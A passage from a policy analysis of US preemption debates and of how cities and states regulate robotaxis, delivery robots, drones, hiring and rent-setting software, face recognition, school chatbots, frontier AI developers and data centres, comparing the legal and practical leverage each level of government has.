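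Peters, Fischer and Little (2026) wrote in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* that by June the full committee still had no bipartisan agreement, and that a Senate committee was reportedly writing its own bill for both cars and trucks. They work at Holland & Knight, a law firm that has lobbied for Waymo. Unless Congress acts before the session ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce the SELF DRIVE Act in a House that Democrats control.

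### Would the freeway ban survive?

The DMV could argue that the SELF DRIVE Act would not affect its November 2026 order against Waymo, because the order still lets the company build, sell and import any vehicle. Smart Cities Dive reported that Adam Raviv, a lawyer at Sidley, thought the bill's January draft might allow rules for vehicles already in use.

Waymo would have a good answer, because it runs its cars instead of selling them and so "introduces" them into commerce mainly by putting them on the road. Federal law already has an exception for manufacturers that introduce cars only for testing, which would be largely pointless if driving an unsold car on public roads never counted as introduction. Waymo could add that a ban on one type of road is a prohibition "in part".

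The DMV could then rely on its preserved authority over traffic law, since a car that enters a closed lane breaks that law. But the order limits one company's permit, while a traffic law normally applies to every driver. Bilirakis's clause on vehicle operation would not help the DMV much either, because the DMV based its order on the system's performance.

The restriction might survive, but the DMV would take a bigger legal risk when it acted overnight. A complete suspension like Cruise's would be harder to defend, because the company could not run driverless cars on any public road.

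### Would a human-monitor rule survive?

Existing federal vehicle law probably would not override a rule like Minneapolis's vetoed ordinance, because the ordinance concerns staffing more than the car's performance. Minnesota's traffic code is a more immediate obstacle to such a rule.

If the SELF DRIVE Act passed, Minneapolis could defend its monitor requirement by arguing that Waymo could still run its cars with a monitor aboard. That defence would fail for Tesla's Cybercab, which has no steering wheel for a monitor to sit behind, so the requirement would completely ban it as a robotaxi in the city.

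Bilirakis's version would give cities an odd incentive to defend their rules as protecting drivers' jobs rather than safety. A city could claim that a jobs rule had nothing to do with the system's performance, which it could not claim about a safety rule. A court might still reject the jobs argument, because a rule that applies only to self-driving cars is hard to separate from their design.

Congress could avoid this dispute by naming monitor rules directly. The *AMERICA DRIVES Act* (2025), an earlier bill about trucks, has a section whose title refers to preempting state laws that require a human occupant. The SELF DRIVE Act has no such section, so a city could argue that Congress knew how to ban monitor rules and chose not to.

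### The surface transportation bill covers trucks

The BUILD America 250 Act, a five-year, $580 billion transportation bill, would have little effect on robotaxi permits because its automated driving provisions apply to commercial motor vehicles, mainly heavy trucks and buses. Peters and colleagues report that the Department of Transportation would have two years to write a standard requiring companies to show that their vehicles are at least as safe as human-driven ones.

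Lawyers and politicians disagree about how far the bill would override states. Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act* calls the bill's preemption narrow because it adjusts an existing process for reviewing state safety rules on commercial vehicles. Under that process, the department can block a stricter state rule if it finds, for example, that the rule has no safety benefit or unreasonably burdens interstate commerce. The office of Rep. Fong, who sponsored the provisions, describes them as a federal framework "over state laws requiring human drivers". If Sidley is right, a state that required human drivers in trucks could still defend that rule before the department.

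The bill would itself require a human operator aboard automated vehicles that carry hazardous materials that need warning placards, or that mainly carry children. It would leave traffic law, taxi rules and ordinary lawsuits over robotaxis unchanged.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2026) approved the bill 62–2 in May, but Congress did not enact it by the September deadline for a new transportation law. After Democrats won the House in November, advocates asked them to start over. Rick Larsen, the committee's likely next chair, refused because "we just don't have the time", according to Wilson (2026), in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*. The truck provisions could therefore return in 2027 even if this bill dies. For now states are writing the rules, and in August the Teamsters sued California's DMV over its new regulations, according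 to Jenkins (2026), in *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*.

### State laws on AI in general

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, an executive order against state AI laws. It directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge these laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws the administration considered onerous. It also called for a federal bill to preempt such laws.

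The order gave the federal government a plan for challenging state laws in court, but a court still needs a basis in a federal statute or the Constitution to strike one down. The order alone could not cancel a DMV freeway restriction or a city's monitor rule. Six months after the order, California, New York and Illinois still had laws on the safety of the most advanced AI models, and members of Congress were proposing to override those laws.

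Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes that proposal. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the 269-page draft in June. For three years it would have barred state rules "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not rules on their use or deployment. A document from Trahan's office gave examples:

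- A California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data would no longer apply.
- Part of a California law on marking AI-generated content would also go.
- The three states' laws on advanced models would give way to federal requirements, which state attorneys general could enforce.

The freeway restriction and the monitor rule, like taxi licensing and traffic law, regulate use rather than model development, so both would probably have survived. A state order to retrain Waymo's software in a particular way would have been more vulnerable.

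The draft drew immediate opposition. Brad Carson, head of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would turn a floor for state legislation into a "federal ceiling". States can set stricter rules than Congress under a floor but not under a ceiling.

By December, Trahan was backing a federal minimum standard that states could exceed. The news publication Transformer counted three major proposals on advanced AI in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026): Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a federal regulator able to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. None has passed, and their passage would therefore not weaken robotaxi permits or local taxi rules.

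### The case for one national rule

Trucks best show why companies want uniform rules. A driverless truck going from Dallas to Los Angeles crosses New Mexico and Arizona. If one of the four states requires a person in the cab, the company must put a driver aboard for part of the trip and may lose much of the money it saves by going driverless. Robotaxis usually stay within one metropolitan area, but some of these areas, including Washington, New York and Kansas City, cross state lines.

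A national regulator could also save 50 states from reviewing the same software. Morrison wants objective standards so that a manufacturer can know "with certainty" whether its vehicle complies. Honda praised the SELF DRIVE Act as a step toward a single national standard, and Tesla said the bill would save lives, according to Fox News' *Autonomous Waymo vehicle strikes student near elementary school in Santa Monica, California*. If most companies' cars became as safe as Waymo's, a state that kept them out to protect jobs would be accepting avoidable injuries.

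Uniform federal rules could also protect the public. The same software can fail in both Texas and California, but Texas must usually let a company try to correct a safety fault before restricting the company. A federal regulator with the California DMV's powers could stop the dangerous driving in every state on the same day.

### The case for state and local rules

The SELF DRIVE Act would not create that regulator. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, told Congress in January that the bill would remove state protections before any federal rule replaced them. He described a safety case as a quiz that companies "write themselves, grade themselves, and never have to turn in" (Brooks, 2026). The last part is overstated, because NHTSA could demand the document. Brooks was also criticizing the January draft, before Latta added the list of preserved state powers. The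 introduced bill still would not require NHTSA to approve a safety case before the cars went into service.

Brooks also warned that robotaxi companies could use their terms of service to send passengers' claims to private arbitration. The bill does not forbid this. A pedestrian who never accepted those terms could still go to court, so the preserved right to sue may protect people outside the car more than passengers.

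Past enforcement also supports the states' case, since California's DMV, not NHTSA, stopped Cruise's driverless service and barred Waymo from freeways. NHTSA can spot national problems more easily, but cities are better placed to notice local ones such as a robotaxi blocking a fire station, which usually won't appear in federal crash reports. Trahan told the January hearing that Congress needed more data on unexpected stops and their effect on emergency crews.

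The "patchwork" argument is persuasive for vehicle design and long truck routes, but it does not justify ending state permits before federal performance tests are written. The existing statute has a better sequence, in which states may act until NHTSA sets a standard and then lose control only of the subject it covers. Congress could keep that sequence for automated driving and expressly protect limits on roads, hours and emergency areas.

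## Could the same levers constrain other AI systems?

California could bar Waymo from freeways because the cars were on its roads and ran under a permit that the DMV could change. Five questions help to show whether a city or state could do the same to another AI system:

- Is the system physically present in the place that wants to restrict it?
- Do officials know who operates it?
- Can people outside the company see it fail?
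- Does it depend on a permission that the government can withdraw?
- Is the local market worth enough that the company would change its product to stay?

All five answers are yes for robotaxis in California, and nearly all are yes for delivery robots. Far fewer are yes for hiring software and chatbots, so governments have often restricted the people who use these systems locally instead of the companies that make them.

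### Delivery robots

San Francisco can restrict delivery robots in ways it cannot restrict robotaxis, because California has not put sidewalk robots under a state agency. In 2017 the city's Board of Supervisors considered a complete ban but settled on a restrictive permit. Its *Ordinance No. 244-17* (2017) lets companies test robots on sidewalks but not run a delivery service with them. San Francisco Public Works, which issues the permits, allows three robots per company and nine citywide. A permit lasts 180 days, and the department can extend it twice, by 90 days each time.

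The ordinance is harsher in one respect than the DMV's rules for robotaxis, which let an operator regain a revoked permit. If a robot company breaks a permit condition and creates a significant risk to the public, San Francisco must revoke its permit immediately, and the company can never get another. The company may appeal to the supervisors, but its robots must stay off the sidewalks during the appeal.

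Starship, then the leading delivery-robot company, accepted the ordinance, according to *San Francisco bans delivery robots*, a blog post by one of its advisers. Starship had no service in San Francisco to lose and was already operating in Redwood City, to the south. The rules hurt Marble more, because it was running robots in the city. San Francisco kept its sidewalks clear, but a market of nine test robots gave Starship little reason to change how its robots worked.

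Chicago admitted delivery robot fleets through a pilot programme in which one city department licenses the companies and manages the terms jointly with the transport department (City of Chicago, 2022). Coco Robotics started deliveries in December 2024. Serve Robotics followed in September 2025, covering 14 neighbourhoods, according to Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025).

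In 2026, a Serve robot and a Coco robot each smashed a glass bus shelter in Chicago within the same week. Government Technology's *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago* reports that the city held the companies responsible for the repairs. Coco called its crash "isolated" and said its robots had covered more than a million miles without hitting a structure like this. The two companies had reported only a handful of safety incidents in Chicago the year before, but their robots had covered fewer than 30,000 miles, too few to estimate how often the robots cause rare injuries. One man had needed stitches after tripping over a Serve robot.

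Daniel La Spata, who represents the 1st Ward on the city council, had already asked residents whether the robots should expand there. In the 1st Ward Newsletter's *Delivery Robots in the 1st Ward* (2026), La Spata reported that 83.7% of respondents strongly disagreed and announced that neither company would expand into more of the ward. People who dislike the robots were probably more likely to answer, so the share among all residents may be lower. La Spata did not ask Coco to leave the small area it already served.

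It is unclear whether one council member could have enforced that decision. But unless the council acts, Chicago's pilot ends in May 2027 and the robots have to go, so the companies will soon need the council's votes. The end date gives Chicago an advantage that cities usually lose once a fleet is running.

As with robotaxis, one fault can affect many delivery robots. On 31 August 2026, several Coco robots blocked a Chicago sidewalk after an error made them all reroute at once, the company said in ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). CBS News' *Chicago lawsuits accuse robot delivery companies Coco and Serve of biometric privacy violations* describes two class actions that Chicagoans have filed over data the robots allegedly collect.

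A state can take the city's power away, as Texas did with robotaxis. At least 23 states had laws on delivery robots by the end of 2022, according to Supply Chain Dive, and they leave cities very different amounts of control:

| State | What a city may still do |
|---|---|
| Arizona | Ban robots from a zone, or from a zone at certain hours, to protect health and safety |
| Iowa | Ban them from particular roads and pedestrian areas where they would be a safety hazard |
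| West Virginia | Enforce rules consistent with state law, but not limit hours or zones |
| Virginia and Wisconsin | Ban the robots, but not add rules of its own |

The last arrangement is odd because a city that wants slower robots near a school must either ban them or do nothing. The Center for Data Innovation's *State and Local Governments Should Support Responsible Deployment of Sidewalk Delivery Robots* (2021) warned that such laws might backfire for this reason. Arizona's approach is better for both sides because it allows a limited restriction for a limited problem.

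### Drones

A delivery drone is as visible as a delivery robot, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) controls the air it flies through. Newton, a city near Boston, found out how little that left to local government after it passed a drone ordinance in December 2016. Michael Singer, a resident who flew drones there, challenged four of its rules. In the US District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Singer v. City of Newton* (2017), Judge William Young struck down all four:

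- **Registration with the city.** The FAA regards federal registration as the only kind allowed unless it approves another.
- **Permission to fly over private land below 400 feet, and over city land at any height.** Federal rules generally keep small drones below 400 feet, so the two rules together came close to banning drones from Newton.
- **Keeping the drone in the operator's sight.** The FAA has its own rule on this and can grant waivers from it.

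Young did not accept Singer's broader argument that federal law leaves no room for local drone rules. The judge cited FAA guidance that land use, zoning, privacy and trespass generally remain matters for states and cities. Newton appealed but later had the case dismissed, according to Rupprecht Law. The ruling therefore remains a single trial court's decision, which judges elsewhere do not have to follow.

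Cities have since concentrated on the places where drones take off. In September 2026 Amazon applied for a land use permit to build a drone base at its warehouse in Portland, Oregon. The city council scheduled a vote on whether to consider a moratorium on such bases. OPB's *Portland considers moratorium on delivery drones* (2026) reported that Amazon cancelled its first permit meeting the day before the vote, and that all 11 councillors present voted yes. State law made the council wait at least 45 days before voting on the moratorium itself. The council had not yet held that vote by early December, but Amazon had already suspended its plan, according to *For Drone Deliveries in Flight, Local Policy in the US Lives on the Ground* (Kaye, 2026). The threat of a restriction was enough to get a pause, as it had been when the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet.

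A moratorium might not keep drones out of Portland. Amazon delivers within 7.5 miles of a base, an area of about 177 square miles, larger than the city itself. Drones from a base just outside the city could reach many of its homes, and if other courts agreed with Young, Portland could not require permission for each flight.

Portland also has limited power as a market. Amazon said in October that it had 16 active drone sites and planned to reach 500 cities and towns by the end of the year. One refusal does not threaten a plan of that size, although many would. Other towns, including Westborough in Massachusetts, have moved to restrict drone operations.

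Companies now need an FAA waiver to fly drones beyond an operator's sight, but the agency has proposed a general rule that would make such flights much more common. Laura Kilgarriff, an aviation lawyer, told Kaye that more cities may then apply land use rules and that companies may test those rules. On 20 November, an Amazon drone hit utility lines and crashed into a garage in Huntington Woods, Michigan. The FAA investigated, while the town could complain but had no permit to suspend.

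### New York City's hiring-software law

Software usually runs on servers outside the city that wants to regulate it, and often no local agency licenses it. A government can still restrict its own use of the software, use by local people and businesses, the developer, or the physical inputs the developer needs. New York City restricted use by local businesses.

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to publish a bias audit every year and notify candidates. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different races and sexes. For example, if it selects 25% of men and 20% of women, the women's rate divided by the men's is 0.8. A ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign in American discrimination law. Fines are $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, according to Columbia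 News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024).

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports the best-known test of the law, in which 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices from 391 employers. The researchers drew the employers at random from a list that included companies known for hiring Cornell graduates or offering many internships, so the sample does not represent every business in the city. The students checked company websites and job listings for up to 30 minutes per employer, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. They found 18 audits and 13 notices, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit.

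The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used automated tools, and the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. Employers largely decide for themselves whether their tools do. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is exempt or disobeying, a problem the researchers call "null compliance". Nearly all the audits they found reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results may also have decided that the law did not cover them.

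The city's enforcement agency did not find out either. New York's state comptroller audited its enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Among 32 companies, the agency had found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found 17 possible ones. The staff also made 12 test calls to check how the city handled complaints, and only 3 reached the right place, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* notes that the agency accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations.

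New York had one advantage over Portland, since few large employers would stop hiring in the city to avoid an audit. But the law struggled because nobody could see the tools at work. Someone who trips over a robot knows what happened and can read the company's name on its side, but a rejected applicant doesn't know whether software made the decision, let alone how it treated other applicants, and so has little basis for a complaint.

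The city could fix part of this by requiring every large employer to declare whether it uses such a tool. A false declaration would be easier to punish than a missing audit. Even without that requirement, the law has led some employers to avoid the tools altogether, according to Columbia News Service. That may protect applicants from biased software, but not from biased recruiters.

### Rent-setting software

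Cities have also banned software that recommends rents. The main target is RealPage, a Texas company whose products suggested rents to landlords based partly on competing landlords' private data. Critics argue that this lets landlords raise rents together without meeting. San Francisco passed the first city ban in 2024, and Philadelphia, Minneapolis and Jersey City followed. San Francisco's ordinance bans both the sale of such software and its use by landlords if it relies on competitors' non-public data.

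These bans are more likely to work than New York's hiring law. Few companies sell the software, so officials know whom to investigate. A city also has direct leverage over landlords because they cannot move their buildings. But tenants see only the rent, not how it was calculated, so cities depend on company records or on lawsuits that force landlords to disclose them.

RealPage sued Berkeley, California, in April 2025, soon after the city passed its ban. The company argued that its recommendations were advice, which the US Constitution protects as speech. It made a similar claim against New York State that November, after the state enacted its own ban. Cities can answer that they are regulating an agreement to share private data and fix prices, and that price fixing isn't protected just because it is done in words. This answer is strong where the software uses competitors' private data,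 but weaker if a ban also covers advice based on public listings. If courts accepted RealPage's broader argument, many other local AI rules would be at risk, because most AI products generate words or numbers that somebody could call advice.

The most far-reaching change to the software came from the federal government. In November 2025 RealPage agreed to settle a Justice Department antitrust case. The terms restrict its use of competitors' non-public data, in part by requiring that data used to train its models be at least a year old. Unlike a city ban, they apply in every city where RealPage sells. The city bans added pressure, but the federal case had begun before most of them passed.

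### Face recognition and a city's own use

A city doesn't need a permit system to restrict its own staff's use of AI. In 2019, San Francisco barred its police and other departments from using face recognition, and several other cities did the same. The companies that make the software have no right to a city's business, so they have little grounds to sue.

The bans were harder to enforce than to pass. The Washington Post reported in May 2024 that San Francisco's police had asked other agencies to run at least five face searches since the ban, none of which produced a match. Austin's police had received results from at least 13 searches by a neighbouring department. In New Orleans, a 2022 ordinance limited police to searches for particular suspects in serious cases, but the newspaper later found that a private non-profit called Project NOLA ran face recognition on more than 200 cameras and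 sent live alerts to officers' phones. The police chief paused the alerts in April 2025, shortly before the newspaper published its findings.

Each of these cities had restricted its own department, but the software kept running somewhere else. A ban could close part of the gap by covering any result an officer requests or receives, whoever runs the search. Someone would also need to check that officers comply, because they might not say in a report how they got a name.

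Other governments have restricted private use of face recognition as well as their own. Since 2021 Portland has barred most private businesses from using it in places open to the public. An Illinois biometric privacy law that lets individuals sue companies had a wider effect. To settle a case under that law in 2022, the face recognition company Clearview AI agreed to stop selling access to its database of faces to most private companies anywhere in the United States. Illinois had no permit to withdraw, but Clearview agreed to the change because the damages could have been enormous.

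Cities also have trouble keeping track of their own AI. The state comptroller found that New York City relies on its agencies to report which tools they use, according to City & State New York (2026). The city replied that its latest annual report had listed a record number of tools. In Portland, Council President Jamie Dunphy has proposed a pause of about a year on new AI tools for the city while it sets up a data privacy office, according to The Portland Focal's *Portland City Council President Proposes Yearlong Moratorium on New AI Software* (2026). A pause would be easier to check than conditions on each tool, since most new tools need a contract. But it would stop useful tools along with dangerous ones, and staff could still paste city records into a free chatbot.

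### The school bans

In September 2026, New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest school districts in the United States, announced bans on student use of generative AI. New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles's is a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (September 2026).

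School districts can make a chatbot hard to use in class because they control accounts, devices and networks there, but they don't control the phones pupils have at home, where they do much of their homework. Teachers also often can't prove that a chatbot wrote an essay, so bans on chatbots probably work best for tasks that pupils complete in class.

The research does not clearly support or count against a total ban. In November, Education Week reported on a Stanford review of 1,686 papers, only 52 of which could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, though neither use helped consistently. A ban treats both uses alike. It may be the only rule a school can enforce, but it also gives up whatever benefit a good tutoring program offers.

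A ban puts little direct pressure on developers to improve their products. The districts could have more influence as customers. Together they teach more than a million pupils, and they could refuse to buy any product that writes a pupil's essay on request. Like an airport, a district that sets terms for its own purchases is in a stronger legal position than one that tries to regulate a company. But a developer could respond with a school version and leave its ordinary chatbot unchanged, so pupils could still use the ordinary one at home.

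### Suing or regulating the developer

States have more power than cities over the companies that make general-purpose AI. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, after Florida had done so in June. According to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry.

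A state can bring these suits even if the company has no servers or staff there, because the alleged deception reached its residents. It doesn't need a new AI law either, since it can use the consumer protection statutes it applies to any product. But while the DMV could stop Cruise's cars before any hearing, OpenAI can normally keep its product available and unchanged until the attorneys general persuade a judge to order otherwise.

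Proving harm is also harder. A camera can show a robotaxi driving through a closure, but a chatbot conversation is private unless the user or the company releases it, and it may be one of many causes of a suicide. The states can use the courts to demand internal records, which could reveal what OpenAI knew, so the suits might produce useful information even if the states lose, provided the records become public.

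Some states have also passed laws for developers of the most advanced models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. All covered developers must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or notify an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's law, due to take effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours for incident reports.

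Under California's law, officials can see risks that outsiders could not otherwise see, but the most capable AI systems do not need a state permit, as robotaxis do. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation in court, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the companies that must publish a plan. The state's emergency office receives the incident reports but cannot order a company to withdraw a model.

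The same law bars California's cities and counties from adopting their own rules on how these developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco therefore cannot set rules for the safety plans of OpenAI and Anthropic, which have their headquarters there, just as it cannot control Waymo's permit.

### Stopping a car and stopping a model

A Waymo in San Francisco runs much the same software as one in Phoenix, but each car is in only one place. The company can take every car off San Francisco's streets, and the police can see whether it has done so. A chatbot has no separate San Francisco copy, and the servers that answer a user there may be answering users in Oakland at the same time.

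The company could instead refuse requests from people in the city. It would usually guess their location from their internet address, which works fairly well for countries but much less well for cities. When the social network Bluesky blocked the whole state of Mississippi in August 2025 over an age verification law, it also cut off some people elsewhere whose phone companies routed their traffic through the state. Users can also get around a block with a virtual private network, which makes their traffic appear to come from another place. Other companies build the same model into their own products, so a city might have to find and block dozens of them.

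A model with downloadable weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, is even harder to stop. Anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy without contacting the developer. A city could order the developer to stop offering the download, but that would not remove the copies people already have.

Even a perfect block on a chatbot would protect a city only partly. Removing all robotaxis from a city keeps them from hitting pedestrians there, but a fraudster in another country can still use a blocked chatbot's model to write to the city's residents. The block would help a child who might otherwise follow the chatbot's advice, but would do little about cyberattacks or other harms that cross borders.

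A national government can do more than a city. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there. It restored the service about four weeks later, with clearer privacy information and a check on users' ages. A city usually has no authority with power over such data, no market comparable to Italy's almost 60 million people and no border that internet companies recognise.

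### Data centres

Local governments do control one large physical part of AI, the data centres where companies train and run their models. These need land, electricity and often water. In August 2025 St. Charles, Missouri, imposed a one-year moratorium on new data centres, and other local governments have since done the same. Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks local opposition, estimated that opponents blocked about $18 billion of American projects and delayed about $46 billion more between May 2024 and March 2025.

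In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex the site of Project Blue, a large data centre that would have used the city's water. The developer then pursued the project outside the city with a cooling system designed to use much less water. The refusal protected Tucson's water supply, one of the main local concerns, but it did not stop the data centre, and the city had no reason to expect any change in the models that would run there.

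AI is generally hard to control through the buildings it runs in. A planning board can set conditions on a data centre's noise, water and power use, but a condition on a model's behaviour would have little to do with land use. The company could also comply at that site and run the model differently elsewhere. Refusing a permit doesn't affect a model that already exists, except perhaps by making it slower or more expensive to use.

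Local moratoria are a reasonable way to protect a town from a data centre, but a poor way to make AI safer. If enough places refused data centres at once, developers would run short of suitable sites and might have to train their next models later. People who think AI is advancing too fast would count that delay as a success in itself. But the shortage would affect all companies, however careful they are, and all uses of computing, including hospitals. It might also push the work to places with weaker rules.

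### When a large market sets the rule for everyone

Local power can extend beyond the border because companies often adopt a large market's rules everywhere when one product is cheaper than two. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, describes how this happens with European regulation in *The Brussels Effect* (2020). It requires a market that is too valuable to leave and difficult or expensive to treat separately. California has often had this effect on American cars, and its freeway order preceded Waymo's withdrawal from freeways in three other states.

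Bradford's second condition explains why the effect would be strong for some AI rules and weak for others. A company trains one main model for many markets, so if California requires safety tests before release, users in Texas get a tested model too. Anyone can also read a safety plan published for California. But a company can easily limit an age check to one state, or sell a special version to a school district. Employers in New York City can publish a bias audit of the hiring tool they use for local jobs and use an unaudited tool in New Jersey.

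So the objection is right about large states that regulate how companies develop AI, but much weaker for a city that regulates how people use it. Its strength also depends on how much the rule costs companies to follow. Publishing a plan costs little, but a company ordered to retrain a model might fight the order in court or withhold that model from the state. Congress could also end the effect with a single law that overrides the states.

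The table below applies the five questions to each system and shows whose conduct governments have restricted. The answers describe typical American cases, so they may differ under a particular state's law.

| System | Physically present? | Operator known? | Failures visible? | Revocable permission? | Local market worth keeping? | Main target of the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis in California | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, from the state | Yes | Operator |
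| Delivery robots | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, where the state allows it | In some cities | Operator |
| Delivery drones | Yes | Yes | Crashes and noise | Local control of launch sites only | Rarely for one city | Physical inputs |
| Hiring software | No | Often unclear to applicants | Rarely | No | Yes, for employers | Local users |
| Rent-setting software | No | Yes | Rarely | No | In large cities | Local users and sellers |
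| Police face recognition | Sometimes, as cameras | Not when another agency runs it | Rarely | Yes, for the city's own use | Rarely for one city | City's own use |
| Chatbots in schools | On school devices | Yes | Partly | Yes, on school systems | For large districts | Students and purchases |
| General-purpose chatbots | No | Yes, unless people run their own copies | Partly | No | For large states | Developer, through lawsuits |
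| Training of frontier models | Only at data centres | Yes | Rarely | No | For large states | Developer, through disclosure |
| Data centres | Yes | Usually | Noise and water use, but not model faults | Mostly before construction | Depends on land and power | Physical inputs |
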